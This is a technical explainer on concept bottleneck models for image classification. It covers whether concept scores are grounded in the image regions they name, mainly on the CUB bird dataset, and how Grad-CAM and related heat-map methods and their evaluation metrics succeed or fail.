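# Locating concepts in images for concept bottleneck models: the reliability of Grad-CAM and text-image alignment

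## Concept bottleneck models and what it means to locate a concept

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores the image on a fixed list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person can look at the scores to see why the model called a photograph a woodpecker, and can change a score that seems wrong to see how the prediction changes. Both uses assume that each score comes from the part of the image that shows the named concept. If the score for "red wing" came from the branch behind the bird, its name is misleading. Researchers therefore try to find the part of the image that each score came from, usually with a heat map, but the heat maps also contain errors.

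A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns an image x into k numbers, the concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a class. Classifiers of faces and animals had used the same two steps in 2009, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form. In that paper's bird classifier, g is a deep network and f is a single linear layer. All the difficult visual processing happens in g, and only f is simple enough to interpret.

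*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) trained a CBM with 211 bird concepts and gave it a picture of a red-headed woodpecker. Each concept score was rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training images, so a negative score is below average. A concept's contribution to a class is its rescaled score times the weight that f gives it for that class. To use invented numbers, if "a red head" scores 3.0 and has weight 0.8 for the woodpecker, it contributes 2.4. If "a rosy breast" scores −1.5 and has weight −0.4, it contributes 0.6, because the lack of a rosy breast also counts in the woodpecker's favour. In the real model, "a red head" made the largest contribution, and the lack of a rosy breast also counted in favour of the woodpecker. The final layer has only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, so a person can read the whole list.

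The sum would be the same whichever part of the photograph g used to compute the 3.0, even the bird's feet.

### Where the scores come from

Koh and colleagues trained g on human labels, using images marked with their class and a list of the concepts present. They tried three ways of fitting g and f. An independent CBM fits g to the concept labels and, separately, f to the true concept values. A sequential CBM fits g first, then fits f to g's scores. A joint CBM fits both at once, with a weight λ on the concept errors, so errors in predicting the class also change g. On birds, the joint model got about 3% of concept labels wrong and misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts.

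Human labels are expensive, and label-free CBMs do without them. Most use CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with text: one turns an image into a vector (its embedding), the other does the same for a phrase. The CLIP score of an image I and a text T is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings u and v,

S(I, T) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The model in *Language in a Bottle* (2022) takes its concepts from a language model and uses these similarities directly as concept scores, with a linear layer on top. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes the same basic recipe, with both encoders frozen and each concept's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the training set.

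Oikarinen and colleagues use CLIP less directly. They keep a separate image network, a ResNet-18 already trained on birds in the case above, and add a layer whose outputs are trained to rise and fall with the CLIP scores across the training images. The training objective standardises both sets of numbers, cubes them so that the highest-scoring images count most, and takes the cosine similarity. They then drop any concept whose match on held-out images is below 0.45. In *Language in a Bottle* CLIP itself produces the score, but here the ResNet does, and it can produce similar scores from other pixels. A map of what CLIP responds to may therefore not show what the CBM used.

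In all these versions, the training target is one number per concept per image, with no coordinates. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, observe that label-free CBMs often score a concept from visually unrelated regions. Labels for whether a concept is present can also be unreliable when a model supplies them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from several vision-language models with the reference labels for 112 bird concepts. For most of the models, the comparison showed only that at least 53% of their "present" labels were correct and that they found at least 58% of the concepts actually present.

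### The CUB birds

Much of the evidence on location comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, 2011). Paid online workers labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, mostly the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. Workers also marked the pixel position and visibility of 15 body parts, and the dataset keeps the median position from five workers per image. These part keypoints make CUB especially useful here because an attribute such as "yellow belly" can be matched to a recorded point on the belly.

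The attribute labels are much rougher than the keypoints. Each image's labels came from a single worker who was not a birder, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which reduced the number from 312 to 112. The resulting class-level labels are identical for every image of a species, whereas the original instance-level labels describe individual photographs. The 112 class-level concepts are still the usual choice, for example in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026).

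The vote removed noise, but it also removed the link between the labels and individual photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels match the workers' original labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels the workers were most certain of raises this to about 84%. In nearly two thirds of the mismatches, the worker saw the concept but the species label marks it as absent, as can happen with a female whose plumage most photographs do not show. In the rest, the species label marks the concept as present but the worker did not see it, often because the part is out of view.

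Class-level labels also let a model that recognises the species get every concept label right from the species' list, without checking the bird's parts in the image. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy well above 82% is reachable only by predicting what is typical of the species. That seems a little strong, since part of the remaining 18% is worker error that the vote corrected, so a careful observer of each photograph would agree with the species labels more often than the workers did. But the 97% that Koh and colleagues report leaves very little room for photographs in which the legs are hidden or the plumage is unusual. They warn in a footnote that a model can reach high concept accuracy through spurious correlations if the validation images share them.

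### Presence, place and cause

A heat map for a concept can be read as answering three separate questions: whether the concept is present in the image, where it is, and which pixels drove the concept score. For example, if a heat map for "black tail" has a bright patch on a bird's tail, a viewer may naturally conclude that the bird has a black tail, that the tail is at the patch, and that the model used it.

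Whether a concept is present, where it is, and which part of the image determines its score are separate questions, and a method can answer one correctly and another wrongly. A heat map has a hottest point whether or not the concept is present, so a bright patch is not evidence of presence. If the map and the score come from different computations, the map can mark the tail perfectly while the score depends on the head. A score can also be right about presence without depending on the region where the concept appears. The two common kinds of localisation map are meant to show different things. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the concept score to show which regions influenced it, while a map of how well each image region matches the concept's name is meant to show where the concept is.

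The concept region is the part of the image where a person would see the concept. The evidence region is the part whose pixels, if changed, would change the model's concept score. A concept is grounded, for a given model and image, when its evidence region lies in its concept region. Retraining the model can change the evidence region but not the concept region. In practice, grounding is a matter of degree, because each output of a standard deep network can draw on most or all of the image, and a few pixels outside the concept region will nearly always have some effect.

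*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal version. It defines a local region for concept j and image x as a minimal set of input features that suffices to predict the concept completely, and it requires that g use nothing outside that region. For "red fruit", the region would be the pixels of the fruit, not the background. The definition works well when the labels describe the individual image, but it gives odd results when applied literally to class-level labels. If the species fixes the label "black tail", then any patch that identifies the species predicts that label completely, so a patch of the head would qualify as a local region for the tail. Defining the concept region by what a person would see avoids this problem, but requires a person or a keypoint that a person has placed.

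### Four hard cases

CBMs can infer tail colour from the head in practice. Saralajew and colleagues built a CBM in which each concept score comes from a single small patch, so the evidence region is known exactly. When they trained it on class-level labels, scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the head. The concept may well be present, and the score correct, but it is not grounded. One objection is that this is good inference, since a birder who glimpses the head also knows the colour of the tail. Raman and colleagues consider a version of this objection and answer that such correlations may make concept predictions accurate but erase the separation between concept and label. That answer seems right for a model valued for its explanations. The birder infers the species from the head and the tail colour from the species, so a CBM that does the same and then gives the tail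 colour as a reason for the species is arguing in a circle.

The concept "large bird" has no single location in an image. Under Raman and colleagues' definition, its local region is the entire image, so every model passes and the test is uninformative. Saralajew and colleagues leave size, overall shape and primary colour out of their location tests for the same reason, and *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) keeps only concepts tied to a body part. Even treating the whole bird as the concept region works poorly for size, which is hard to judge from a photograph without a background object for scale, such as a leaf or a fence post. For such concepts, one can still reasonably ask about presence and cause, but mostly not about location.

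Pose can hide a concept. A swimming duck has legs, and its class-level label may include their colour, but the legs are not visible in the image. The concept region is empty, so a high score for "orange legs" cannot be grounded, whatever produced it, although class-level scoring would mark it as correct. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the term concept hallucination for concepts inferred from context when they are not in the image. Instance-level labels are a better guide here, but they also contain errors, as some workers ticked body and tail attributes for photographs that show only a head.

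Background can also predict the class. Koh and colleagues built an extreme example, TravelingBirds, by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new scene. They paired each species with one kind of place in training and reshuffled the pairings at test time. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of test images, and the CBMs misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts, which means that in training each concept appears against several backgrounds and correlates less with any one of them. However, the CBMs' concept error was around 7%, roughly double that on the original photographs. Some of the rise may come from the pasting itself, but a rise is also what one would expect if background had leaked into the concept scores.

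A concept score can rightly depend on the background, though, if the concept names something there. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman et al., 2021) mentions a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the snow behind them. If a CBM had a "snow" concept, a score driven by the snow would be grounded, and the explanation would show a poor reason for predicting "husky", but if the same pixels drove the score for "pointed ears", the explanation would hide that reason. For most of their datasets, but not the bird dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately included concepts like "snow" by asking a language model what is commonly seen around each class.

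### Reading and correcting

A wrong evidence region makes an explanation misleading because the concept's name no longer describes what its score measures. If "black tail", "white belly" and "striped wing" all have their evidence region in the head, the explanation may list the same reason three times under different names. A score can also contain information about the class that the concept's name does not cover. Margeloiu and colleagues showed this with knee x-rays graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. They trained joint CBMs with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 for the CBMs and 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors. The CBMs' extra accuracy must have come from other information in the x-ray that was included in the concept's score.

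Correcting a score by hand can fix a prediction, but it is less reliable when the score doesn't track the concept it is named for. Oikarinen and colleagues had a model that mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because "a hat" scored 2.70; setting that score to 0 fixed the prediction. In sequential and joint CBMs, however, f learns its weights from the scores that g produces. Saralajew and colleagues argue that if the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, f learns to treat it as evidence of species. If a person then looks at the beak and enters a new value, that value describes only the beak, but f still weighs it as evidence of species. If a dozen scores depend on the head, misreading the head can also make all twelve wrong, and correcting the beak score leaves the other eleven wrong.

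An independent CBM is less exposed to this problem because f learns from true concept values, and Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped it most. On CUB, however, both those values and the corrections were class-level labels. The simulated expert replaced the scores of visible parts with values typical of the species and set the scores of hidden parts to 0. Koh and colleagues call the results optimistic partly for this reason. These corrections give the model information about the species, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence of what would happen if a person reported only what the photograph shows.

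## How a localisation map is scored

A localisation map gives a number to every part of an image, and researchers score such maps in two main ways. One is to compare the map with a region or point that a person has marked, which tests whether the map finds the concept's location. The other is to use the map to mask the image and measure how the model's output changes, which tests whether the map finds the pixels that caused the output. Neither method tests whether the concept is present, because researchers usually score only the maps of concepts that the labels list as present. For example, if a swimming duck's legs are hidden, researchers normally leave the map for "orange legs" out of the average, even if it strongly highlights the water.

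### Overlap with a mask

Some datasets include a mask for each concept, meaning the set of pixels where an annotator saw it. CUB marks its bird parts only with points, but RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs, has masks for 18 attributes such as horns and tails. To compare a map with a mask, a researcher first binarises the map by choosing a threshold and keeping only the cells above it. If B is the set of kept cells, M is the mask and |B| is the number of cells in B, the three measures are

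IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

Dice = 2|B ∩ M| / (|B| + |M|)

compact IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B|

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of cells that the map and the mask share by the number that at least one of them covers. Dice divides the number of shared cells by the average size of the map and the mask. Compact IoU divides it by the size of the map alone. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Compact IoU to stop large highlighted regions from inflating the score. All three scores range from 0 to 1 and measure spatial overlap.

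*JAFAR* (2025) computes Grad-CAM maps from a vision transformer at a resolution of 14 × 14 = 196 cells, then enlarges them. In an example at this resolution, a black tail covers 20 cells, the binarised map covers 40, and they share 15. Together they cover 20 + 40 − 15 = 45 cells, so the IoU is 15/45 = 0.33. Dice is 30/60 = 0.50, and compact IoU is 15/40 = 0.375.

If forty cells were scattered at random, about four would land on the tail, for an IoU of 0.07, a Dice of 0.14 and a compact IoU of 0.10. The map therefore scores well above chance. But the chance score depends on the size of the concept. If a concept filled half the image and the map kept a random half, the IoU would be about 0.33 and the Dice 0.50, the same as the tail map's scores. An average IoU over concepts of very different sizes therefore means little unless the chance level is reported with it.

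Moving the threshold changes all three scores, although the map underneath stays the same:

| Threshold | Cells kept | Cells shared with the tail | IoU | Dice | Compact IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| High | 16 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| As above | 40 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Low | 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

At the highest threshold, compact IoU is perfect and IoU is at its worst, because compact IoU does not count the 16 tail cells that the map misses. Compact IoU is what statisticians call precision. Dice adds little to IoU because, for a single map, it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank maps in the same order.

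The choice of threshold can therefore change the result of a comparison between methods. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) set the threshold at a multiple of each map's mean value and tuned the multiple for each method on held-out images. The best multiple ranged from 0 to 5, so one shared threshold would have favoured some methods over others. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) uses two measures that don't require choosing a threshold. The first takes the map's strongest pixels, as many as the mask contains, and gives the fraction that lie inside the mask. If 13 of the 20 strongest cells in the example lie on the tail, the score is 0.65. The second, the energy-based pointing game, divides the sum of the map's values inside the mask by their sum over the whole image. It works like compact IoU without a threshold, and its chance level is the mask's share of the image, here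 0.10.

Published overlap scores may also reflect factors other than overlap. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang and colleagues weight their overlap scores by the model's classification accuracy, so a model can score lower for naming the wrong class even when its maps are in the right place.

### The peak against a point

The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced, looks only at the highest point of the map. If that point falls on the named object it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. The score is

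accuracy = hits / (hits + misses),

which the paper computes for each kind of object and then averages. It also allows a margin of 15 pixels around the object, since some of the maps were only 7 cells across before enlargement.

A point chosen at random hits the object with a probability equal to the object's share of the image, or about 0.10 for the tail. The practical baseline is much higher because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Always pointing at the centre, whatever the image shows, scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 27.7% on the more crowded scenes of COCO. One established mapping method, applied to one of the networks, scored 68.1% on VOC, slightly below that baseline.

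As *CAMERAS* (2021) points out, the pointing game ignores how precise the rest of the map is. The 40-cell map above scores a hit if its strongest cell is one of the 15 on the tail and a miss if it is one of the other 25, but its IoU is the same either way. Scoring by peak and scoring by overlap can rank two methods in opposite orders. The 2016 paper tested a plain map and a contrastive one, which subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant" and so tends to keep only the most distinctive part of the animal. With the same type of network, the contrastive map scored 85.1% in the pointing game on VOC and the plain map scored 79.3%. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in an ImageNet photograph, the contrastive map failed on 57.0% of images and the plain map on 38.7%.

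With CUB's keypoints, researchers can also measure how far the peak is from the right place. The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) is the share of peaks that fall within a chosen distance:

PCK(α) = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ / s < α]

Here dᵢ is the distance from the peak to the keypoint for the i-th of N image-concept pairs, s is a reference length, α is the threshold, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Saralajew and colleagues use α = 0.15 on images 224 pixels wide. They describe s as the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, but their formula divides by 224 pixels, which matches the allowed distance they report of about 34 pixels. A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the image, so a random peak would fall within the allowed distance roughly 7% of the time.

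At α = 0.50 the radius is 112 pixels, and a circle around a central keypoint covers 79% of the image. Since Saralajew and colleagues crop each photograph around the bird, nearly any point on the bird is then close enough. Their patch-based CBM with class-level labels, which predicts tail concepts from the head, scores 0.42 at α = 0.15 and 0.946 at α = 0.50. The same model trained on instance-level labels scores 0.48 and 0.946, so the difference between them disappears at the looser threshold. Averaging across parts also hides large differences at the strict threshold, where the class-level model's 0.42 combines 0.80 for head and bill concepts with 0.01 for tail concepts.

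A relative test avoids having to choose α. Saralajew and colleagues take two concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail, and test whether the peak for one is closer to its own part than to the other's. The class-level model scores 0.519 and the instance-level model 0.569, where chance is 0.5. These results are much less favourable than 0.946.

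All these scores measure location and ignore false positives. Saralajew and colleagues evaluate a pair only if the concept is present, the annotator was fairly sure of it, the model predicts it and the keypoint is visible. A model that also detected black tails on white-tailed birds would therefore not score any lower.

### Four images in a grid

Masks and keypoints have to come from people. The Grid Pointing Game needs only class labels. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) introduced it with grids of 3 × 3 images, and the usual version now has four images in a 2 × 2 grid, each from a different class. The researcher feeds the whole grid to the model, makes a map for one of the four classes, and computes

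score = (positive map values inside that class's image) / (positive map values in the whole grid).

A perfect map scores 1. A map spread evenly over an n × n grid scores 1/n², which is 0.25 for four images.

The game roughly tests whether a map finds what caused the model's output. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) use only images that the model classifies with at least 99% confidence when each is shown alone, so that each image should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. They note that scoring a map against a box around the object assumes the model uses nothing outside the box, but networks are known to use context. The grid allows for context because a branch behind the bird is in the same image as the bird. For the same reason, the game cannot test which part of the bird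 a map finds. A map for "black tail" scores a perfect 1 even if it lies entirely on the head or entirely on the branch.

Even a low score can be misleading. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two different breeds of dog, where features of the lower dog raise the model's score for the upper one. A map that highlights both dogs loses points, but it may describe the model correctly. The problem is likely to be worse for concepts than for classes. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to CBM concepts on CUB, where the other three birds in a grid may well have the same kind of beak.

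When a map highlights the wrong image in the ordinary grid, nobody can tell whether the map or the model is responsible, so Rao and colleagues built a stricter version called DiFull. It passes the four images through the network separately and gives each its own classification layer, so no pixel in one image can affect the score of another. The top-left and bottom-right images show the same class. Any value that a map for the top-left image places on the bottom-right image must be an error, and Grad-CAM makes this error by highlighting both.

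### Masking the image and watching the output

Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain test cause without any annotation. The researcher rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the image by it, pixel by pixel, so that highlighted areas stay visible and the rest goes dark. Let p be the model's probability for the class on the full image and o its probability on the masked one. Over N images,

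Average Drop = (100/N) Σ max(0, p − o) / p

Average Increase = (100/N) Σ 1[o > p]

Average Gain = (100/N) Σ max(0, o − p) / (1 − p)

If masking lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop is 25%. If it raises the probability to 0.90, the image counts towards Average Increase, and the gain is 0.10/0.20 = 50%. A good map should have a low drop and a high increase and gain, because the pixels it keeps should be enough for the prediction. None of the three metrics has a fixed chance level, so a value is hard to judge without a deliberately bad map for comparison.

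In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) tested a map called Fake-CAM, which is 0 in the top-left corner and 1 everywhere else, whatever the image shows. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a standard network (VGG-16), Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% and an Average Increase of 45.5%. Grad-CAM had 66.4% and 5.9%, and the best genuine method had 26.1% and 24.8%. Both measures therefore ranked Fake-CAM above the genuine methods tested, even though it explains nothing about the network's predictions.

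Fake-CAM's drop is low because the masked image is almost the original. Its increase is high because darkening one corner changes the probability slightly, up or down, and Average Increase counts every rise as a full success, so a meaningless change scores close to half. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) added Average Gain, which measures the size of the rise and is close to zero for Fake-CAM. *Integrated Grad-CAM* instead fixes the area, keeping only the strongest 15% of pixels before it measures the drop, so a map can't score well by showing everything.

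Poppi and colleagues also proposed a combined score that penalises large maps, and Fake-CAM does badly on it. But Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, found that a map of 0.5 almost everywhere scores about as well as genuine maps. The score treats such a map as half the size, and a network can usually still classify a dimmed photograph. They then tested the measures on artificial images of circles, squares and triangles pasted onto busy backgrounds. Every shape had the same range of backgrounds, so only the shape could reveal the class, and they could compare each map with the known answer. Of the measures tested, Average Drop agreed least with that answer. I would not put much weight on small differences in the ranking, since a network may need only the corners of a triangle, but the result is consistent with the evidence from the fake maps.

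The same pattern may already affect CBM results. Among the four models compared in *SL-CBM*, the one whose concept maps had the best Average Drop (0.55%) also had the worst IoU (4.65%). Zhang and colleagues note that Grad-CAM maps for the transformer-based CBMs often highlight the whole image, which would produce this combination.

These formulas can also misjudge concept maps, because they use the class probability. If a model can recognise a species from its head, a map for "black tail" that wrongly marks the head keeps the class probability high and gets a good Average Drop, while a map that marks the tail gets a bad one. To measure evidence for the concept itself, the formulas should use the concept scores before and after masking as p and o.

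Masking also produces images unlike any the model saw in training. Rao and colleagues point out that a blanked-out patch can still influence the prediction through its shape and position. Part of a measured drop may therefore come from how unusual the masked image is.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it marks the concept region and faithful if it marks the evidence region. It can be both only when the concept is grounded, meaning that the evidence lies in the concept region.

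The main objection to scoring maps against human masks is that a map can show correctly what the model used and still score badly. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a tumour classifier trained on x-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The model learns to look for the cross, so a map that highlights the cross is correct, but a doctor would call it a bad map. Similarly, if a model scores "black tail" from the head, a faithful map has an IoU of 0 with the tail, while a map that outlines the tail exactly has an IoU of 1 and hides the fault. Choosing a mapping method by IoU would mean choosing the one that hides the fault. Zhang and colleagues report evidence in *Opti-CAM* that good localisation and a good explanation of the classifier do not necessarily go together.

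The objection is right that comparing a map with an annotated mask cannot, on its own, show whether the map or the model is responsible for the score. A low IoU may mean a bad map or a badly grounded model, and a high IoU may mean a well-grounded model or a map that finds objects regardless of what the model does. The annotated masks are still needed, because a test that hides parts of the image can confirm that the model relies on a certain patch but cannot show whether that patch is the tail.

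The two kinds of test have to be used together and in order. A researcher can first hide the cells the map marks and check whether the concept score falls further than when an equal area elsewhere is hidden. If it does, the map marks at least some of the evidence the model uses, and the map's overlap with the mask then shows whether that evidence lies on the named part. If the score barely changes, the overlap describes the map but gives little information about the model.

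Saralajew and colleagues combine the tests in a similar way. The evidence region is unambiguous in their patch-based model, so the distance from its peak to the keypoint measures grounding directly. They also blur parts of the bird and measure how the scores change. For the class-level model, blurring the head lowers the scores far more than blurring other parts, which agrees with the position of the peaks. A poor PCK for tail concepts can then be attributed to the model, whereas with a Grad-CAM map it could come from the map itself, because the map is less directly linked to the score.

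## How Grad-CAM turns a concept score into a map

Grad-CAM draws a heat map for one chosen output of a trained image network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Most of their examples explain class scores such as "tiger cat", but the method works for any output that has a gradient, including a single concept score in a CBM. Grad-CAM makes two approximations. It describes each filter's influence with one number for the whole image, which is harmless in some networks and badly misleading in others. It also treats each cell of a deep layer as a description of the pixels directly beneath it, which is rarely quite accurate.

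### The algorithm

Suppose the model gives the concept "black tail" a score s for one photograph. If the model then converts s into a probability, Grad-CAM still uses s. The last convolutional layer produces one feature map per filter. Each map is a small grid, and its value Aᵏᵢⱼ in row i and column j is the strength of filter k's response there. A ResNet-18, for example, has 512 of these grids, each with 7 × 7 cells.

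Grad-CAM first computes the gradient ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ for every cell, which is the rate at which s would change if that one value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map to get that feature map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds them all up cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

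Finally, Grad-CAM rescales L to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because these probably belong to other objects in the image. Keeping them raised the error rate for drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs from 59.7% to 75.0%. Dropping them therefore makes sense for finding objects, but it also hides which cells lowered the score. If one cell adds 5 to the score for "black tail" and another subtracts 3, the map shows only the 5.

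The rescaling also gives any map with some heat in it a maximum of 1, however low the concept score is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals almost none. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still marked the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it is also a reason for caution when reading a CBM's explanation, because a map can neatly outline a tail when the model has almost ruled out the concept.

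### Forty-nine cells

In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. *CAMERAS* gives this ratio, about a thousand pixels per cell, as typical of deep layers. A bird's beak 20 pixels long and 10 high fills about a fifth of one cell, and a leg 4 pixels wide and 30 long fills about an eighth. The rest of the cell is face, feathers or sky. Since each cell has only one value, the map cannot separate the beak from an eye in the same cell.

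Enlarging the map adds no detail. A single hot cell becomes a smooth blob that peaks at the centre of the cell, up to 23 pixels from the beak. Saralajew and colleagues allow 34 pixels in their keypoint test, so the map would count as a hit. The same map would do badly against a mask of the beak, because the IoU can't exceed about 0.20 if the threshold keeps an area the size of one cell.

Selvaraju and colleagues had this problem with a finer grid of 14 × 14 cells. When they used Grad-CAM maps as the starting point for outlining objects, the results missed thin bicycles, and they suggest the low resolution as the cause. Earlier layers have finer grids, but the maps got steadily worse in those layers, where filters respond to small local patterns rather than object parts.

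### When the map is exact

Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the average of its cells. If a linear layer then computes the concept score from these averages, with weight wₖ for feature map k and a constant b, the score is

s = b + Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = b + (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ (Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The second version reorders the sums, which splits the score into one part per cell. The quantity in brackets, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ, is the map from an older localisation method called class activation mapping (CAM). If its negative values are kept, the map's average plus b equals the concept score exactly.

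Grad-CAM gives the same picture in this case. The gradient is wₖ/Z at every cell of feature map k, so averaging it loses nothing, and rescaling the map removes the constant factor 1/Z. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets among the networks that end this way. Grad-CAM is therefore exact for a label-free CBM that puts a linear concept layer on a ResNet's pooled features.

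If the step from concepts to classes is also linear, the map for a class is a weighted sum of the concept maps before Grad-CAM removes negative values. A hot patch on a woodpecker's head in the class map could therefore come from "a red head", "a long beak" or a dozen concepts together.

Some CBMs insert a nonlinear layer between the pooling and the concept score. All cells of a feature map still have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients still loses no information. But the map now shows how the score would respond to small changes in the feature maps for this photograph, and its cells may no longer add up to the score.

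### When the average has the wrong sign

Networks such as VGG-16 don't pool each feature map to one number. They feed every cell separately into the next layer, with its own weight, so the same feature can raise a concept score in one part of the image and lower it in another. A small example shows what averaging does here. Take one feature map of 2 × 2 cells and a linear layer after it, so that each gradient is simply the weight of its cell:

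| Cell | Feature value | Gradient | True contribution | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | −1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (−1 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the 4 in the top left cell by 1 and shows heat of 4. But that cell contributes −4 to the concept score, so erasing the feature there would raise the score by 4. After rescaling, the cell is still the brightest spot on the map. The sign is wrong because the other three cells, where the feature is absent, have positive gradients that make the average positive.

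HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed, multiplies each value by its own gradient before adding anything up:

Hᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ (∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ) Aᵏᵢⱼ)

In the example, it computes −4 and shows nothing, because negative values are removed. Draelos and Carin prove that for any convolutional network ending in a single fully connected layer, the HiResCAM map marks exactly the cells that raise the score. They give no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers.

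They compared the two methods on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 modified to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from HiResCAM's exact ones for all 20 kinds of object, but they overlapped slightly better with human outlines. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 31.8% on the ResNet, against 29.1% for HiResCAM, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps found Grad-CAM's bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM is less faithful, but it looks better and scores better against the outlines here because averaging tends to spread the heat over more of the object.

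Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network in which the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect on any class score. They took a variant of VGG-16 with 14 × 14 feature maps and permanently set to zero all the weights leading out of the lowest 9 rows of those maps. The network still had the right class among its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

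They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the dead zone. To measure how much of each map lay in the dead zone, they divided the square root of the sum of squared map values there by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map scores 0 and a perfectly even one scores 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on one set and 0.22 on the other, while HiResCAM scored 0 on both. Grad-CAM therefore favoured the upper animal but also highlighted the one in the dead zone, which could not have influenced the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple untrained network with the same kind of restriction and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not blank.

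None of this applies to a CBM with global average pooling and a linear concept layer, where the two methods agree. A reader should therefore check how the network computes the concept score from its last feature maps before trusting a Grad-CAM map.

### From cells back to pixels

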